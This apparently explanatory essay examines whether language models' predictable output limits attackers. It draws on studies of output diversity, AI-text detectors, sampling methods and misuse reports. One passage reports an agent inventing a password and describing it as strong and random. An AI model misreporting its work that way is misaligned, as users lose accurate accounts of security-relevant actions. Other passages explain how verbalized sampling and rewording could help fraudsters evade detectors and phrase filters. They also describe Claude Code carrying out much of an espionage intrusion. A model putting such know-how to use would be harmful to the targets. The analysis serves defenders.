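The tool helped less when the models had to decide for themselves whether to randomise. Foster used a game that one can restate as an attack on one of two targets, A and B, while a defender guards one of them. The attacker earns 1 for attacking the guarded target, 2 for attacking B when it is unguarded, and k for attacking A when it is unguarded. The defender earns 2 for guarding the right target and 1 otherwise. If the attacker chooses A with probability q, the defender's average earnings are

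guarding A: 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q

guarding B: q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q

These are equal at q = 1/2, where the defender gains nothing by favouring either target. The prize k does not affect this result, so the attacker should attack A half the time even when A becomes far more valuable. The defender should adjust instead, by leaving A unguarded with probability only 1/k.

Without the tool, all six models went after the bigger prize, A, choosing it in 95% to 99.7% of replies at k = 8. In an earlier experiment with the same game, 96% of people did the same. With the tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna used it in most decisions and came close to the right mix. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the two prizes were equal, but in only 7% when A was worth more. Foster estimated how much an opponent could gain by studying half of each model's replies and playing against the other half. Against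 four of the six models, the opponent earned about 4% to 14% more than it would have against correct play.

Software agents likewise don't always use the tools they have. Irregular found that OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, sometimes made up a password itself although it could have run a proper generator, and then described the password as strong and random. Some agents often generated passwords properly when asked to set up a secure database server, but could invent them when the request did not mention security.

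A prompt can sometimes replace the tool. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) reports that a prompting method let a model defend itself against ten strong rock-paper-scissors programs in 100-game matches, even though only the programs could see the history of moves.

Predictable choices are a bigger obstacle for an agent that picks targets, times or names without instructions to randomise than for a person who can run a random number generator. They may also hinder users who do not realise that the model's choices follow a pattern.

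### How well defenders recognise machine output

A random number can choose among options on a list, but it does not change how a model words a message or lays out a program. Outputs can all differ and still share a recognisable pattern. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.2 seldom repeated a whole password, yet nearly all of its passwords began with the letter v. Irregular estimated the strength of one 20-character password from GPT-5.2 at about 20 bits, instead of the expected 120. When Irregular searched the code-sharing site GitHub for fragments typical of Claude's and Gemini's passwords, it found dozens of matches.

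Detectors now recognise long passages of machine-written prose very well. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 36,427 documents from 24 collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, with no tools and only a simple prompt, recognised 97% of the fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, also recognised 97% and flagged none of the human documents.

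The best models could also identify which company's model had written a text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This could help a defender who has learned the habits of one model. But no model was right for more than 35% of texts from eight other companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot, which are Chinese developers of open models. A defender would therefore have more trouble identifying the model if an attacker ran an open one on their own computers.

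These results come from essays, news, fiction, reviews and similar writing, averaging 751 words per document. Many fraudulent messages are much shorter, and Desai and colleagues left non-English text out of their false-positive figures. Accuracy also fell to 77–81% for the leading commercial models when a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or edited the prose. Part of that drop reflects a strict definition of AI writing, since some of those documents differed from the human original in only about 2% of their words. Checking 1,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol also costs about $27, which is cheap for a school but expensive for a mail provider that handles billions of messages.

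Other tests show that results depend heavily on the choice of detector. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and gave Pangram an overall score of 0.982, GPTZero 0.909, and all four open-source detectors less than 0.9. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran earlier versions of Pangram and GPTZero on the same 1,000 articles, and the two disagreed on 118. On 108 of those, Pangram labelled the article AI-written and GPTZero labelled it human, so a defender would have had to decide which to trust.

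The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as a detection. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found few false alarms when a detection meant that GPTZero had labelled the whole essay AI-written. The rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" and lower-confidence labels also counted. A defender who wants to catch partly machine-written messages therefore has to accept more false alarms.

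Machine-written code has a recognisable style as well. Arctic Wolf, a security company, searched collections of malicious software from February 2025 to February 2026 using rules that matched typical signs of AI-written code, such as tutorial-like comments, numbered steps and emoji. The rules flagged 22,331 files. Antivirus programs that look for known signatures had missed 39% of these files when Arctic Wolf collected them, since a file can share the style of machine-written code without matching any known malware. The detection rate can't be calculated from this count, because the rules miss AI-written files that lack these signs.

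Few of these programs may ever reach a victim. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined 405 malware samples that involved AI in some way. Only 12 had appeared on computers the company protects for its customers, and most of the samples were demonstrations, security tests and researchers' submissions.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a script that criminals developed to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. Google's analysts concluded with high confidence that a model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the script had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and a severity score that the model had made up. These typical features of model output helped the analysts identify how the criminals had worked, but did not prevent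 the criminals from finding a new flaw.

There is less evidence on propaganda. The same analysts saw signs that influence campaigns had used AI to help write articles, but had not found those articles in circulation. The campaigns may not have published them, or the analysts may not have recognised them.

### When looking typical helps

Defenders look for anomalies as well as repetition, so an attacker who wants to pass as ordinary may benefit from typical output. In *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary*, Beckwith (2026) calls on defenders to watch behaviour as well as the traditional signs of an attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group found two malware families that contained large amounts of model-written filler, apparently meant to make the programs look harmless. In one family, the model's comments identified the filler as unused.

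The stylistic patterns that identify a model can also make its users harder to tell apart. Arctic Wolf notes that machine-written code has similar features whether a state-backed group or an ordinary criminal asked for it, which removes clues investigators used to rely on.

Detecting machine-written text also becomes less useful for identifying fraud as more honest people use models. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are fraudulent, that a model wrote all 100, and that a detector catches 97% of AI-written text with almost no false alarms. It flags 97 fraudulent messages. If honest senders use a model for 1% of their messages, it also flags about 96 honest ones, so half of the flagged messages are fraudulent. If they use a model for 20%, the same detector flags about 1,920 honest messages, and only 5% of the flagged messages are fraudulent.

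Still, an attacker who sends many messages has to vary them to pass as ordinary. Suppose 40% of honest messages open with the same greeting. One message with that greeting is unremarkable, but ten unrelated honest messages would all have it only about once in 10,000 times. A mode-seeking imitation of honest mail can make every message plausible and still leave the group detectable, because honest mail also contains the less common greetings. To send many messages without standing out, an attacker would need a mass-covering imitation of honest mail.

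Whether typical output helps an attacker therefore depends on what the defender compares it with. It helps when the comparison is with ordinary activity, as with a single message to a stranger, software meant to pass for routine administration, or an attempt to hide which group wrote a program. Predictability hurts the attacker when the defender can compare the attacker's choices with earlier ones, as in repeated attacks on a few possible targets, secrets that an opponent tries to guess, and campaigns that use many messages or accounts.

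It is less clear whether predictability hurts an attacker who impersonates a particular person, because the message has to be typical of that person. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name, from the text alone, the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. Individual styles can evidently be distinctive, so a generic message might look wrong to a colleague who knows the supposed sender well. A stranger would have nothing to compare it with, though a mail provider could if the fraudster sent thousands of similar messages through it.

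## Why the limit may be a habit that sampling and prompting undo

An attacker who needs varied messages could get them from an ordinary model if the less typical outputs are rare rather than missing from its distribution. A request with a known set of right answers can test this. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, had a small chat version of Llama 3.1 name a random US state. Its probabilities were uneven, but no state was missing, and at every step the tokens that could continue a state's name all ranked above those that could not. A program given the number of tokens to keep could even out their probabilities and make the model name every state about equally often.

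Few harmful requests have fifty known answers, so the view that narrowness is only a habit also needs evidence from more open tasks.

### Where the narrowing comes from

In 2022, users comparing OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with davinci, an older base model, noticed that the newer model answered some questions in almost the same words every time. When they asked it for a random number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97. Many of them blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. It later emerged that OpenAI had probably tuned this model by a related method instead, which suggests that RLHF is not the only cause.

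Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across answers to different prompts, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026).

West and Potts compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions of it. Each model produced 1,500 random whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the tuned models' choices were at least roughly ten times as far from uniform as the base model's. Like the tuned models, the base model chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

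They also held small poetry contests on four topics, each with five poems from the base model and five from each of two tuned models. The poem people judged most original came from the base model all four times. The base model never won for pleasantness and won only once for preference. Preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08), which suggests that training a model on people's preferences will make it somewhat less original.

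West and Potts add that the tuned models' weakness at mixed strategies may be good for safety, because people use such strategies in competitive and possibly deceptive settings. This is close to saying that the weakness limits misuse by accident. But anyone can download the base version of Llama 3.1, which lacks that limit.

Going back to a base model can lower quality, however. Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published the result of every training stage. In story writing, a language model judge rated the fully tuned versions above the base model more than 97% of the time. Across 15 tasks, the version tuned for step-by-step reasoning kept 38% of the base model's variety in meaning, and the ordinary chat version kept 34%. Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On one set of programming exercises, the loss was only 38% as large when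 the researchers counted only correct answers.

The reasoning version lost most of its variety during instruction tuning, which used examples from only two other models. The chat version, which learned from a broader mix of examples, lost less at that stage and more during preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that the effect of instruction tuning depends on the model and the data, and that some models end up more varied than the examples they were trained to imitate.

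Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing as a branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step:

B = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the model's output distribution and N is the number of tokens in the text. In the Llama models, tuning cut B by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. If B stayed at those values for ten tokens, the base model would have about 62 billion plausible openings and the tuned model about six.

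When Yang and colleagues gave base models a short opening in the style of a chat assistant, the models' branching factor also fell quickly. The researchers suspect that tuning mainly steers a model onto narrow paths that pretraining had already created, much as an assistant's opening words led Fortier and colleagues' base model to the river. If so, the tuned model may retain most of the original distribution, and different text could bring it out. Unexpected text partway through an answer did widen the model's choices again, at least for a while.

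### How raters' tastes narrow a model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the narrowing to the people who rate answers for preference training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters give familiar answers higher marks even when they are no better, training on those marks will reward typical answers. Leaving out a noise term, Zhang and colleagues write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

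r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

The first term is the answer's real quality. In the second, π_ref is the probability a base model assigns to the answer, which stands in for familiarity, and α is the weight raters give to familiarity. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from a public collection of ratings. Raters still tended to call the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

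The usual form of preference training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. With β as the weight of the penalty, the best solution is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Equally good answers have the same exponential factor, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Suppose a base model gives three equally funny jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 5. After training, the probabilities are about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. The first joke now dominates, although it is no funnier than the others. Under this formula, a preference for familiar text can make the other two rare but can never reduce their probabilities to exactly zero.

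The estimates of α may partly reflect quality, because the more familiar of two equally correct answers may also be clearer. The theory also leaves out the narrowing that happens before preference training. In Zhang and colleagues' own measurements, poems from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 45.4 out of 100 for variety in the base version, 20.8 after instruction tuning and 10.8 after preference training, so most of the loss came before the model had learned from any preference ratings.

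### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes only the prompt. If a user asks for one joke about coffee, the most probable response is the most typical joke, and they show Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all giving the same one. If the user asks for five jokes, the most probable response is a typical list of five different jokes. In what the researchers call verbalized sampling, the user asks for five jokes with the probability of each, and they argue that the response will then roughly reflect how common different jokes were in the pretraining data.

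The tests covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 outputs per prompt. The automatic score in the table is low when the outputs are similar in meaning and would be 100 if they had nothing in common. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task and measure | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
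| Poems, automatic | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, automatic | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, automatic | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling multiplied the automatic scores by 1.6 to 2.1. A plain list without probabilities achieved 59% to 89% of that gain, presumably because a model that writes several jokes in a row can avoid repeating itself. The probabilities mattered more in the human ratings. Lists with probabilities raised the ratings for both jokes and stories, while plain lists did nearly as well for jokes but had almost no effect on stories.

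*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from asking models to include probabilities when they answer simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o gave 93% of the right ones when asked simply to list them all and 87% when also asked for probabilities. The corresponding figures for a small Llama model were 92% and 94%. An attacker who wants to choose at random from a long list of ordinary options may therefore only need to ask for the list.

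In the Llama model whose poems had become much less varied, verbalized sampling restored variety to about 67% of the base model's level, compared with 24% for ordinary requests. The larger commercial models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety from it as the smaller ones. That comparison covers only four models, all from 2025, but if the pattern holds, verbalized sampling will work better on more capable models.

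A campaign's messages need to vary as people's messages do if they are to pass as ordinary. Zhang and colleagues tested something similar using recorded conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity. When models played the potential donor, verbalized sampling brought the spread of donations closer to that of real participants. The models' language was still harder to read than people's, so a defender might still have noticed the difference.

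The researchers also report that verbalized sampling did not make models less safe. If this holds for requests from determined attackers, the method would vary the answers a model gives without getting it to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

### Rare rhymes in a million poems

If models can still produce unusual outputs, but only rarely, a large enough collection should contain some. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) used 16 open models to generate 1,130,888 poems in 15 forms on 248 topics. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Mistral's Ministral 3 models began 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

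The models could also produce many rhymes that they rarely used. Each model produced between 9,817 and 20,077 different rhyming pairs, counting only line endings at most two lines apart. But the most common 1% of pairs, roughly 100 to 200 of them, accounted for 31% to 50% of all occurrences. In a collection of 1,442 published poems by people, the top 1% accounted for 12%.

That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Published poets are likely to be unusually inventive, as Matthews and Hamilton acknowledge. Each model also wrote about 50 times as many poems as the human collection contains. A larger collection includes more pairs that occur only once or twice, so the top 1% includes more pairs and its share rises, even if the writer's habits stay the same.

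The long tail of rare rhymes is less affected by this problem, and the second view predicts it. However, the models were responding to 70,680 different prompts, and a rare rhyme may have appeared only because somebody asked for a poem on an unusual subject. The collection is therefore good evidence that varied requests produce rare outputs, but weaker evidence that repeating one request does. Varying requests suits a fraudster who can change the names and circumstances each time, but it helps less with a single fixed problem that needs an unusual solution.

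Some habits were specific to particular models. Gemma 3 models used the word "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. An attacker could hide such habits by mixing the output of several models, though habits the models share, such as using the word "light", would remain.

The rare words in the collection include mistakes as well as inventions. Qwen models used "unrelentless" in 20 poems, and OLMo models wrote "unwavsystem", apparently in place of "unwav'ring". Any method that simply makes rare outputs more common could make such mistakes more common too.

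### Why a high temperature produces nonsense

In Zhang and colleagues' formula, training affects equally good answers exactly as a low temperature would. Sampling at a high temperature doesn't exactly reverse this effect, because the formula applies to whole answers, whereas a sampling program applies temperature to one token at a time. A high temperature therefore also makes senseless tokens more likely.

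Suppose that at temperature 1, each step has one sensible token with a probability of 99% and five senseless ones with 0.2% each. If a single senseless token ruins a text, the chance that a text of 100 tokens avoids them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising the temperature to 1.5 increases the senseless tokens' combined probability from 1% to 7.4% at each step, and the chance of avoiding them all falls to 0.926¹⁰⁰, or about 0.05%.

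The damage is greater if more tokens share the same 1%. Fifty senseless tokens at 0.02% each would have a combined probability of nearly 15% at T = 1.5. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense in any given place. The example overstates the damage in one respect, because models can often continue sensibly after a single odd word.

Users who tried higher temperatures on text-davinci-002 in 2022 found that its stock answer hardly changed at 1.4 and that the text soon became incoherent at 1.9. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, calls the temperature setting "useless" on models with mode collapse. West and Potts used temperature to adjust for differences in entropy and found that the tuned models' bias towards certain numbers persisted. If the bias were simply a loss of randomness, that adjustment would have removed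 it.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues identify two separate obstacles. The first is that a few sensible tokens have nearly all the probability, while the others are in a long tail that also contains nonsense. The researchers prove a limit for a simplified case where all sensible tokens rank first and probability falls by a constant factor from one rank to the next. If nearly all outputs have to be valid, the share of the possible valid outputs that the model effectively uses is at most about

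2^(−m)

where m is the number of steps at which more than one valid choice exists. With ten such steps, that is about one in a thousand, whatever the temperature.

The second obstacle is that sensible tokens do not always rank above senseless ones. They did with the names of states, but in open-ended tasks such as storytelling the two kinds were mixed together far down the list, so no cut-off based on rank can keep all the sensible tokens and remove all the senseless ones. Larger models ranked them only slightly better.

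To find out what the cut-offs were missing, the researchers completed the text after each candidate token and had another model judge the result. For the first two tokens of each output, they then sampled only from the tokens that had passed. This raised the average variety in meaning to 0.40, compared with 0.25 for the best ordinary temperature setting that kept at least 80% of outputs valid. The scores varied widely between prompts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, the result supports the view that the distribution contains usable alternatives, and it suggests that finding them requires some judgment of the output, which changing the temperature does not involve.

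Modest changes in temperature are more useful, at least when combined with a better prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4 on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Verbalized sampling balanced variety and quality better than ordinary requests did on both models, and adjusting the temperature improved that balance further.

### The dispute over min-p

Min-p sampling is meant to make high temperatures usable. It drops every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. Suppose a model is choosing a metaphor for time. "River" has a probability of 0.95, "sculptor" has 0.01, and twenty senseless tokens have 0.002 each. At T = 2 without a cut-off, the senseless tokens have a combined probability of 45%. A min-p setting of 0.1 removes all twenty and keeps "sculptor", which at this temperature is just over a tenth as likely as "river". The probability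 of "sculptor" rises from 1% to about 9%.

This works only because "sculptor" started out more likely than any of the senseless tokens. If its probability had been 0.001, a cut-off low enough to keep it would have kept all twenty of those too. At T = 1, min-p would have removed "sculptor" as well and made "river" certain.

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024), which introduced min-p, cites several independent replications. The developers of another sampling method reproduced min-p's benefits on science and mathematics questions at medium to high temperatures, and separate tests that included creative writing produced broadly similar results. The question-answering results show that min-p can preserve accuracy at high temperatures, but they do not measure variety.

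The evidence on variety is weaker. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a 2025 reanalysis, also led by Schaeffer, of human ratings that min-p's developers had collected. It reported that the developers had left out a third of the scores, and it found no advantage for min-p in quality, variety or the balance between them. The developers then ran a second human study, which they read as confirming their claims, but the critics found no advantage there either. In *Artificial Hivemind*, most pairs of answers remained very similar under min-p sampling.

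Independent measurements by Banayeeanzade and colleagues fall between the two positions. At its best settings, min-p reached an average variety score of 0.29, compared with 0.25 without a cut-off and 0.33 for top-k sampling, an older method that keeps a fixed number of tokens. These differences are small relative to the spread of the scores. On present evidence, an attacker would gain more from changing the prompt than from switching to min-p.

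### New wording and new ideas

A model can vary its wording while repeating the same idea. Karouzos and colleagues compared the Olmo 3 base model with its reasoning version on story prompts, and found that their measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while their measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone who measured only wording would have concluded that tuning made the stories more diverse.

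Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning while the model is running. But the only inference-time remedy they tested was switching off the model's reasoning, which barely changed the variety of its answers. They did not test list requests or other prompt changes, so their result does not conflict with the gains from verbalized sampling.

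Schaeffer and colleagues did test different prompts, rewording a request for a metaphor in five ways, and their results show why the choice of measure matters. In one version, they asked the model to write as a poet known for startling images. In another, they asked it to work out what most models would say and then choose something else. They collected 50 answers for each combination of topic, model and prompt, using 12 topics, 15 models and six prompts, including the original. The poet prompt more than tripled one measure of how much the answers varied in meaning.

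The number of distinct ideas hardly changed. When a language model sorted the answers by core idea, the original prompt produced the equivalent of 3.3 equally common ideas and the poet prompt 4.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the answers the model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the share of answers it could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45% under the strongest rewordings. Some of those answers may have contained new ideas that the count missed, while others may have just been obscure.

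There is somewhat better evidence that verbalized sampling changes ideas, because Zhang and colleagues told their human raters to judge stories by plot. The average rating rose modestly, from 2.74 to 3.06 on a four-point scale.

A fraudster could therefore use rewording to get past a filter that looks for repeated phrases. A filter that groups messages by their story would be harder to evade, since about a third of the classifiable answers had the same idea even with the strongest rewordings.

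## Why attackers may not need novelty

A fraudster can keep using the same story in every message unless someone filters for it. The third view applies this reasoning to attacks in general. Most harm comes from known methods, and language models let more people use those methods, faster and at lower cost. If so, limits on a model's novelty do very little to limit attackers.

Uplift is the usual term for how much more a person can do with a model than without it. It depends on the person. An experienced intruder may finish a week's work in a day, while a beginner may manage something they couldn't do before. In both cases, the model can supply something new to the user that others already know.

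Suppose, using invented figures, that known methods cause 95 units of harm a year and new methods cause 5. A model that increases only the harm from known methods, by half, raises the total from 100 to 147.5. If it increased both by half, the total would be 150, so the limit on novelty prevents only 2.5 of a possible 50 units of added harm. But if a model without that limit multiplied the harm from new methods by ten, the total would be 192.5, and the limit would be preventing 45 units. The third view therefore holds only if new methods account for little of today's harm and that harm would not grow enormously once models can help with it. The available figures mostly concern the first condition.

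### Old flaws still work

The US telecommunications company Verizon compiled its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* using data from almost a hundred organisations. The report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, most of them from the year to October 2025. Excluding errors and misuse by insiders, 31% of breaches began when an attacker exploited a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. Another 16% began with phishing, in which a deceptive message tricks the recipient, and 13% with stolen login details. So even if all the exploited flaws had been previously unknown, more than two thirds of these breaches would still have begun in some other way.

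Attackers often exploit old software flaws. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. Verizon examined a year of attack data for 991 of them and found that nearly half were attacked almost every day. Of that group, 80% had been in the public register of software flaws since before 2024, so defenders had about two years to install a fix.

Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogued flaws found on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. In a separate set of scanning records, 35% of detected instances of flaws were still open after four weeks. Suppose five organisations all had a particular flaw a month ago, and each has an independent 35% chance of still having it. The chance that at least one is still vulnerable is 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88%. An attacker who doesn't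 care which organisation they break into therefore has little reason to look for a new flaw.

AI may also make old flaws more useful to attackers. Verizon found that the longer attackers have gone without exploiting a flaw, the less likely they are to return to it. After about a year without attacks, it is no more likely to be exploited than a flaw nobody has ever attacked. One explanation is that each flaw needs its own tool, and attackers can write and maintain only a limited number at once. Verizon notes that automation could change this. A model that writes these tools with little human effort would let attackers use more of the flaws that are already public.

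In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint warning issued on 22 June, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote that AI lowers barriers for attackers and keeps shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) describes this time as shrinking "from months to mere hours", but doesn't include the measurements behind that claim. If fixes take weeks, attackers who need only hours have plenty of time to exploit a flaw after it becomes public.

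The agencies' advice included fixing flaws faster, replacing unsupported systems and limiting access, and they acknowledged that these actions "are not new". That fits the third view. But the agencies also expected AI development to reveal previously unknown flaws, and their statement contains no cases or counts to show how much of the danger comes from known flaws and how much from unknown ones.

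Figures that separate known from unknown flaws are hard to find. According to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026), attackers exploited 29% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue for 2025 before the public knew about them. That is a share of flaws, not breaches, but if it also applied to the 31% of breaches that began with a flaw, about 9% of all breaches (0.29 × 0.31) would have begun with an unknown one. The true figure could be lower, because attackers keep using flaws long after they become public, or higher, because a single unknown flaw in popular software can expose hundreds of organisations at once. Either way, unknown flaws are too common to dismiss, although people evidently found many of them without much help from AI.

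### What attackers ask models to do

Breach statistics seldom show whether an attacker used a model, so Verizon used data from Anthropic, which had banned 793 users of Claude for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic matched their requests to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques kept by the US non-profit MITRE. The median user had sought help with about 15 techniques.

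Verizon then counted how many known malicious programs and hacking tools already used each technique. Across 9,897 observations, the median was 55 programs and tools, and fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with one or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect". An attacker can get that sort of help from a model's most typical output.

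In a longer analysis of largely the same data, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned over a full year. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts scoring at least medium rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, while the median number of techniques stayed at 16. Users asked somewhat less often for help building malicious programs and more often for help operating inside a network they had already entered.

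This change is an example of uplift without novelty, because the techniques are old but more people can use them. Anthropic notes that work inside a breached network used to require technical knowledge, and that AI can now do it for less sophisticated attackers. However, only 54 of the 832 accounts used a model to move from one machine to another within a network. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk scores.

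The most dangerous operation in the data used an unremarkable set of techniques. Anthropic reported this espionage campaign in November 2025, and its operators broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The operators connected Claude Code to freely available security-testing tools and let it carry out much of the intrusion by itself. Claude scanned systems, exploited a flaw, collected login details and decided what to examine next. People set the overall direction and controlled the final removal of data.

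The new element was how the operators connected the parts, and Guru and colleagues credit them with it. A model that produced no original ideas could still have done most of the work. An operation can therefore still be original despite mode-seeking if a person supplies the one unusual element and the model does the routine labour.

### Phishing and fraud

Phishing accounted for 44% of the network intrusion methods that the banned users in Verizon's data sought help with, more than any other method. A year earlier, Verizon found that AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled. Yet phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in several years. Verizon suggests that models help less experienced groups write decently in their victims' language, but that better writing may not be enough to fool more people.

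This is evidence against large uplift, so it also weakens the third view, which depends on AI making familiar methods more harmful. But the evidence is limited. The number of attacks can grow while their share stays steady if other kinds of breach grow too. Verizon also counts only breaches of organisations, which leaves out fraud against individuals, where fluent messages may matter more.

OpenAI's case reports describe some of that fraud, but individual cases can't show how common it is. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* summarises one from February 2026, in which a group in Cambodia used a fake dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. The operators wrote some prompts by hand and used automated chatbots to keep other conversations going. Romance scams are an old crime, and the model helped the group maintain many conversations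 with less human work.

Some frauds need a lot of variety, but attackers can get it from the task. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes people who used automated prompts to produce convincing résumés for deceptive job applications. They tailored each résumé to a particular job description, so differences between the jobs accounted for much of the variation.

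### Old propaganda methods with some AI help

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes an influence campaign run from Russia and another run from Iran. The Russian operators set up a supposed research centre in Latin America and hired local staff, who apparently did not know who they were working for. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published seems to have been the staff's own research, not AI-generated text. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) adds that the operators impersonated officials and tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

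Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material with it. They did use it for some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. At least some of the campaign's false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, higher than any operation it had previously disrupted.

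The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used their names to pitch articles to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, published or republished by about a dozen outlets, one with almost two million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, prepare the pitches and write batches of comments for social media. The comments attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI concluded that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

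The two campaigns got furthest where they borrowed credibility from real researchers or established publications, and the mass-produced comments did worst. The published accounts don't report any test of whether the comments failed because they all sounded alike, as a supporter of the first view could argue. In an earlier NPR story carried by LAist, OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said that AI helps propagandists with volume and translation, but not with getting material in front of people in a way that seems credible. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that a Chinese campaign about American data centres had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. If distribution is the main obstacle, more original text would not help such campaigns much.

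### Cases that nobody reports

These reports describe only attackers who were caught, and familiar methods are easier to detect. Suppose 10% of misuse involves unusual methods, and a company detects half of the familiar misuse but only a tenth of the unusual. Among the detected cases, 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.45), or about 2%, will be unusual. A figure like Verizon's 2.5% is therefore compatible with a true share several times as large.

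Guru and colleagues narrowed the sample further after detection by including only accounts detailed enough for them to classify the techniques. The classification can also hide novelty, because ATT&CK lists kinds of technique, not individual attacks. An attack on a previously unknown flaw may fall under a category with dozens of known tools. The script that Google's analysts traced to criminals who had AI help exploited such a flaw, so it could count as ordinary. Verizon warns that "rare" in its analysis means uncommon within the existing catalogue, not new. All 13,873 actions that Guru and colleagues recorded fitted the catalogue, even though it had no entry for the autonomous coordination that made the espionage campaign unusual.

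No single company sees everything an attacker does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes users who asked ChatGPT to look into automating more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. It also links people whom OpenAI had disrupted earlier to an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed. An attacker could use a commercial model for routine tasks and privately run an open model for anything unusual, so the company's records would contain only the routine tasks.

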